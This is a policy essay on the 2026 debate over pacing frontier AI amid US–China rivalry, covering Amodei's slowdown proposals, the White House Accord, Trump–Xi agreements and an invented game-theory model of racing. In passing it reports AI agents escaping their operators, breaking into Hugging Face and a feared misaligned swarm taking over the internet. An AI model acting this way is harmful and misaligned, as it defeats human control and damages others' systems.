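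The signers wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI that automates AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi stressed this limit in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but thought the letter showed that many people inside the laboratories expected automated research to accelerate soon and were terrified of it.

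Unlike the 2025 petitioners, these signers made competition part of their argument. They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. A reader could accept this argument without trusting Beijing. Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed. Tools for checking compliance matter most if the companies and governments instead face an assurance problem, in which each would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. The signers seem to have assumed that they do.

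The signers were writing to an administration that already interfered with advanced models, but not in a way they could build on. According to Fortune (2026), officials had spent two months restricting some models and releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune suggests that the signers may have kept their wording vague for this reason.

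### Amodei asks for a slowdown and for chip controls

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

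He still thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 the models showed the faults that researchers needed to study, and an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
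- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Within days, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for a slower pace. Some signers of the July letter also had the power to slow the work down, but that letter did not call for it.

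Amodei's slowdown plan also kept the rivalry with China. He wanted Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that pacing AI development would not sacrifice the American lead. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in developing AI, and Amodei still held that view.

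If American laboratories slow down, chip controls make it harder for Chinese ones to overtake them, so a politician who fears China can still support a slowdown. But the combination would require China to accept limits while it remains behind, which is roughly what Bernard Baruch asked of the Soviet Union in 1946. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides.

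Bauschard (2026, *The Race to What?*) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei doesn't say which abilities the lead would consist of, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei's account of the July incident makes that question harder for him to answer. The Toda Peace Institute objects to Amodei's reliance on a coalition of democracies, since a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members alike.

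Other critics focused on who was calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition encourages carelessness but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. His suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei's concern is genuine, as Karpf is willing to grant, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could also protect their position.

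The same month, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, telling its members that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. The council is a natural audience for such a warning because Washington and Beijing both have permanent seats, but either can veto what it proposes, and a briefing doesn't commit anyone to act. Hinton, Bengio and other researchers also published a paper that September, warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could control. Neither appeal included a way to get the two governments to act together.

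### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials answered Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The commerce ministry said it proved that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

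*Global Times* interviewed three Chinese researchers, who gave fuller reasons. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation but was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Stan remarks that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

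The essay was also poorly timed. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models, an accusation China's commerce ministry called groundless. Chinese officials who read Amodei's demand for more protection against copying had good reason to connect it with that accusation.

Little of this disputes that AI is dangerous. Guo said all parties should work together, and later that month, in Washington, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", as Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports. Chinese officials rejected a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, but have not said they would accept one on equal terms. China also describes the danger in national terms. In the same week as Amodei's essay, a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage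 in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. *Noahpinion* argues that a slowdown will not work unless China's leaders become frightened too.

### Trump's reply, and the lead he wanted to keep

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on 14 September. He called the demands for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. After meeting Xi later that month, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he intended to keep it, CBS News reports.

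On that estimate, his reason for refusing is weak. Even Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, valued a long lead because it would let the leader stop for some months at a critical moment. A president who believes his country is 12 to 24 months ahead has more room to slow down than one who thinks the race is close. Trump could reply that a lead is easier to lose than to regain, but he would then need to estimate how much of the lead a slowdown would lose.

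ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, attempts a humanity-wide framing. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow so closely. It compares these laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they copy answers from released American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and train on similar data at lower cost.

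The article considers two kinds of slowdown. If Washington limited the laboratories' computing power or their use of AI to automate research, the United States would lose much of its lead but probably not all, partly because each step up in ability takes several times more computing power and China is short of chips. If companies kept developing models but delayed their release for longer safety tests, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. But the second policy would not slow the growth of capabilities, so it would do less about the acceleration that worries Amodei.

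These are estimates about policies nobody has tried, and they depend heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following American laboratories. If Chinese laboratories rely more on their own research, as Kyle Chan suggested in testimony to Congress, an American slowdown would shrink the lead more. The article also uses Trump's test of a good policy, whether America stays ahead, so he could take its advice without coming to see AI as a danger to everyone.

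### The White House Accord

On 29 September six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD. The page-long document calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

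| | Amodei's plan, 12 September | White House Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether safeguards work |
| Speed of development | Common limits on unchecked progress | No limit among the four kinds of control |
| China | Coordination if compliance is verifiable, with chip controls kept | No joint limits among the four kinds of control |
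| Enforcement | Governments should require other companies to match Anthropic's evaluators | Voluntary, though the measures could later become law |

Some of the Accord's content does come from the shared-threat view. Its signers agreed to monitor whether their models are aligned and to ensure that AI systems do not hack into computers unintentionally. Neither commitment depends on having a rival. Loss of control had been missing from the duties the Commerce Department gave its renamed AI institute in 2025, but after a summer of such incidents, the White House was willing to endorse both commitments.

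The Trump administration was not willing to slow anyone down. Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf's worry about self-regulation applies more strongly to the Accord than to Amodei's plan, because Amodei had asked governments to compel companies that did not volunteer. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

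### November

Trump sounded more cautious at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, says he described "super intelligence" as almost entirely good but with harmful elements that people needed to be very careful with. He concluded from this that the United States should oppose any "globalist" regulation that might stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi reports that he called for cooperation but describes no specific safety mechanism.

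Bessent had changed his emphasis too. He told CNBC the two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the same interview he said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The governments had also arranged a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence.

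That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for Congress to pass. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and some means of pacing the most advanced work. He credited the Accord with encouraging steps like his first one. He also said that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

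thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the belief underneath, that careful companies can make the risk very small. Amodei has to believe this, the blogger argues, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building superintelligence in order to set an example of safety. People who doubt that anyone can control such a system will find the new proposals too weak, whatever they think of China.

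The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. In Shenzhen, six weeks before the deadline, Trump said the United States would not allow rules to control the technology.

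## Can the two framings coexist?

On 20 November 2026, the day after he rejected "globalist" regulation in Shenzhen, President Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as new for a president who had insisted that rules would help China take the lead. At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI. Trump evidently saw no conflict between sharing guardrails with a rival and beating it. Others were already debating whether the two are compatible.

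### Where people stand

Futerman thinks the shared-threat and rivalry framings mostly exclude each other, because their measures conflict and Sears's cases suggest that governments choose the national ones. But people can hold both views. Amodei, for example, signed the extinction statement and also wants an American lead. Futerman's claim is more plausible for policy, because a government can't speed up and slow down the same laboratories at once.

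Aschenbrenner's answer is to get ahead first and then use part of the lead to work on alignment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different answer on CNBC on 20 November, saying that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead because Chinese models were dangerous and American frontier laboratories were the best defence against them (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He wanted the lead as protection from other people's AI, but it would not help if an American system escaped its makers. He also said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". He may have meant deliberate attacks by criminals, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier.

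Many specialists in US–China relations want the two countries to compete while managing a few shared risks together. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, says Washington also wants to manage risks jointly, but wants to keep its technological advantage. Proposals of this kind range in ambition from an emergency telephone line to Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown with chip controls still in place. The position is therefore easy to agree with in general, and the main disagreement is over which risks the two countries should treat as shared.

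### Critics who reject both framings

Jon Lindsay, who teaches international security at Georgia Tech, thinks the argument starts from a mistake. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he puts the chance that a single system will surpass people in every kind of thinking at close to zero. He treats predictions of abundance, extinction and Chinese domination as versions of one religious story about the end of the world.

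He also thinks the story proves nothing because it contains contradictions, and in formal logic anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, in which AI is both a key determinant of world order and a force that destabilizes everything. These claims are less contradictory than he suggests, since nuclear weapons both kept the superpowers from fighting each other and brought them close to destruction.

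Lindsay is more persuasive about who benefits. AI companies call for safety rules that would burden smaller competitors, and defence contractors gain from talk of a Chinese or Russian victory. He concludes that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse are both "useful for selling AI products and policies". If so, the two framings coexist easily, because the same people can profit from both. Khlaaf and Myers West made the related argument that fear of China and fear of extinction reinforce each other.

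Events since November 2025 have both weakened and supported Lindsay's argument. The July 2026 incident showed that a system can escape its operators without being an AGI, so his doubts about AGI are not enough to dismiss the fear of losing control. But the incident fits his list of real dangers, which includes organizations that expect too much of automation and become too complicated to manage. He also worries about officers who lose their skills by depending on AI, and about governments that start wars because they overestimate what AI can do. China and the United States could both make these mistakes, so even someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has a reason to want their armed forces to talk to each other about automation.

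### A game with invented numbers

An invented example can show when a shared danger is enough to stop a race. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates.

Two states each choose whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 8 and the other gets −8. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 0. Each state that races also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that would lower both states' results by 100. On average, this lowers each state's result by 100*p* if one state races and by 200*p* if both do. The table lists State A's result first.

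| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 5, 5 | −8 − 100*p*, 8 − 100*p* |
| State A races | 8 − 100*p*, −8 − 100*p* | −200*p*, −200*p* |

A state that expects its rival to hold back compares 5 with 8 − 100*p*, so racing pays only if *p* is below 0.03. A state that expects its rival to race compares −8 − 100*p* with −200*p*, so racing pays if *p* is below 0.08. This leaves three ranges:

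- Below 0.03, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back.
- Above 0.08, each state does better by holding back whatever the other does. The shared danger is enough to prevent a race.
- Between 0.03 and 0.08, each state does best by doing what the other does. This is an assurance problem.

Suppose *p* is 0.05. Each state gets a payoff of 5 if both hold back and −10 if both race. A state that was sure its rival would hold back would do the same, since racing alone would bring only 3. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets −13, so it will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that its rival will too. Otherwise it will race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

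Suppose both states come to fear being left behind more, so that they count it as a loss of 20 instead of 8. The upper threshold rises from 0.08 to 0.20, but the lower one stays at 0.03 because it depends only on what a state gains by racing alone. At a danger of 0.10, a state used to hold back whatever its rival did. Now it will race if it expects its rival to race, even though the chance of catastrophe is one in five when both race. At a danger of 0.05, a state will hold back only if it is 88 percent confident that its rival will too, up from 60 percent.

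In this example, both governments still believe that AI threatens everyone and still prefer mutual restraint to a race, and neither has become greedier. Fear of the rival has only widened the range of danger levels at which that belief is not enough to secure restraint. Someone who thinks the framings are incompatible could say that Washington and Beijing fear each other so much that no believable danger would reach the upper threshold.

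People who want to lead first would object that the game treats a lone racer as no more careful than one in a close contest. If a lone racer in the game instead adds only half of *p*, because it has time to be careful, then racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile up to a *p* of 0.06 instead of 0.03. So confidence that a leader would be careful makes it more tempting to break an agreement.

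Managing risk together also has a drawback in the game. If joint safety work cuts *p* from 0.05 to 0.02, a race does less harm, and each state's payoff is −4 instead of −10. But at 0.02 each state races whatever the other does, so the work rules out mutual restraint. It is worth doing if a race is coming anyway, but it could be harmful if the two governments were close to an agreement.

Unlike the players in the model, real governments don't know *p*, and Washington and Beijing may hold very different estimates of it. They also choose repeatedly and by degrees, and each can punish the other for cheating, which could sustain restraint even below 0.03. The model leaves out companies, which race as well as states, and it treats the two sides as equals, although the United States is ahead. The thresholds also depend heavily on the loss assigned to the catastrophe. If it were 1,000 instead of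 100, they would fall to 0.003 and 0.008, and a small danger would be enough to stop the race. The model can therefore show the direction in which fear changes the two countries' choices, but not which range they are in.

### Loss of control at a hearing about China

Loss of control came up in Congress in June 2025, at a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The House Select Committee on China, which exists to deal with the rivalry, held the hearing. Mark Beall testified about one race with China and another of humanity against its own creation. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on his AGI Safety Act.

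The hearing on China gave people a chance to raise the shared danger, which counts against the idea that talk of China always drives out talk of that danger. But the organizers had already put the American lead in the hearing's title, so members could raise loss of control only as a complication. The committee's November 2026 report on Chinese AI was about copying, market share and cyberattacks, so its members had not made the second race part of their main work.

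### The September agreement

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote that the dialogue was to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council used almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI", and neither version commits either country to any limits. The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese promised it "in" November.

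The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reports that analysts saw no breakthrough at the summit but valued the new working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

The incident channel is the part most clearly based on a shared danger, since it would be useful even to two countries with no trust in each other. Experts described to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, how it might be used. Paul Triolo, the technology analyst who considers the chip controls a failure, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks,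 and said that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

None of this works unless officials know about the incident. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. The White House Accord that American companies signed days after the summit was voluntary. Washington might therefore have to require American companies to report incidents in order to keep its side of an arrangement with China, even though officials had cited China as a reason to oppose rules of this kind.

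A government that reports an incident, such as its agents breaking into a power company, also tells its rival what those agents can do. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Incident reports could persuade both governments that *p* is higher than they had thought, but they would not show whether the other side was secretly racing, which a state needs to know in an assurance problem. To find out, the two governments would have to share information about training or let someone check it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.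 He still saw the talks as a way of building confidence.

### A speech, then a chip rule

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the policy as combining competition with shared responsibility. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This went further than the September text. Such testing methods can help prevent loss of control in any country, and the two countries can share them without revealing how to build a stronger model.

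Six days later the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials had advised that they did not cover selling computing power as a service. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, and it formally repeals Biden's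 Diffusion Rule.

The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale, a law firm, takes this as a sign of a split within the administration. The statement also means that Bessent's Treasury was working on the rule at about the time he was preparing his speech on shared responsibility. The scandal at Nvidia probably affected the timing. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting chips to China.

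The rule shows that the policy is far from one designed around a common danger. A limit meant to protect everyone would apply to the largest projects, whoever ran them, and 750 chips is tiny beside the millions that Amodei thought AGI would take. The new limit depends on where the customer is headquartered, so an American company could rent a hundred times as many chips in the same building without breaking the rule.

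The rule could still help people who want joint limits, because exporters have to keep records of who owns and uses the computing power they supply, and inspectors checking a treaty would want much the same records. Chips already installed abroad can also need a new authorization if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule could make Beijing either less or more likely to race. A state that can't get enough chips may be unable to race. But the rule also gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear falling behind, and if they can still race, they would need far more confidence in Washington before holding back. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

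### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Lawyers expected the chip rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting. The Chinese government published an account of the talks that day, while the American account came mostly from what Trump and Bessent told journalists afterwards. The Chinese column below follows the report by the state news agency Xinhua, as reproduced in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

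| | Chinese account | American officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI should "always" remain under human control | Humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes |
| Major military action by AI alone | No mention | Both presidents oppose it |
| Rules for AI | More communication and coordination on security risks | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate" regulation |
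| The race | No mention | The United States must stay ahead |
| Chips | No direct mention | At most older chips for China, and less access through data centres abroad |

The Chinese wording is broader, since "always" would cover laboratory experiments as well as military weapons, while the American wording is more specific but applies only to the military. Xinhua did not mention the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had said he expected. It reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", which makes AI sound like another item of trade.

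The military understanding is the most concrete result, and it extends the agreement Biden and Xi reached on nuclear weapons in 2024. But it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments have not explained how they would monitor it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they would also need to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approves each recommendation in a few seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording.

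On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration about a shared danger. According to Global Times, it repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Rivals can evidently endorse such a statement while keeping their arsenals. The three presidents made no similar statement about losing control of AI, although Xi and Trump had both said that AI needed watching.

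Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he expected the rivalry to leave it unaffected. Keeping the two separate is a reasonable way to protect the agreement from a quarrel over chips, but it also means that the agreement does not limit the rivalry. Neither army has to give up a weapon, and neither country's laboratories have to do anything. Frudd reports that five days after the September summit ended, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

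### Coexistence, or a narrow channel?

Trump and Bessent each used both framings within a single public appearance, so the two do not strictly exclude each other. These events fit better with the weaker claim that one framing wins whenever their measures conflict. Washington chose to protect the American lead on chips and the speed of development, where restraint would have reduced it. It accepted the shared danger as a reason for talks, an emergency channel and a promise about military decisions, none of which reduced that lead.

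The arrangement is a narrow channel for talks, and the race continues as before. In a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the Shenzhen summit would not change the basic American choice to compete. The channel may still matter. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. If an accident like the one in July crossed a border, a working phone line might keep a government from mistaking it for an attack.

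Trump also gave a reason for limiting regulation that had little to do with China. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Neither better relations with Beijing nor a perfect system for verifying China's actions would remove that objection.

Others were moving faster than either president. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay arguing that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than them. He wanted researchers to depart from the "default path". Less than two years earlier he had paid for the advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the AI war, and he still ran a laboratory competing in it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, shared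 the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Her party had won control of Congress that month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats to press the administration for stricter controls on advanced chips, so the new Congress may want both a tougher policy towards China and slower AI development at home. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to settle tariff cuts there, along with the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.
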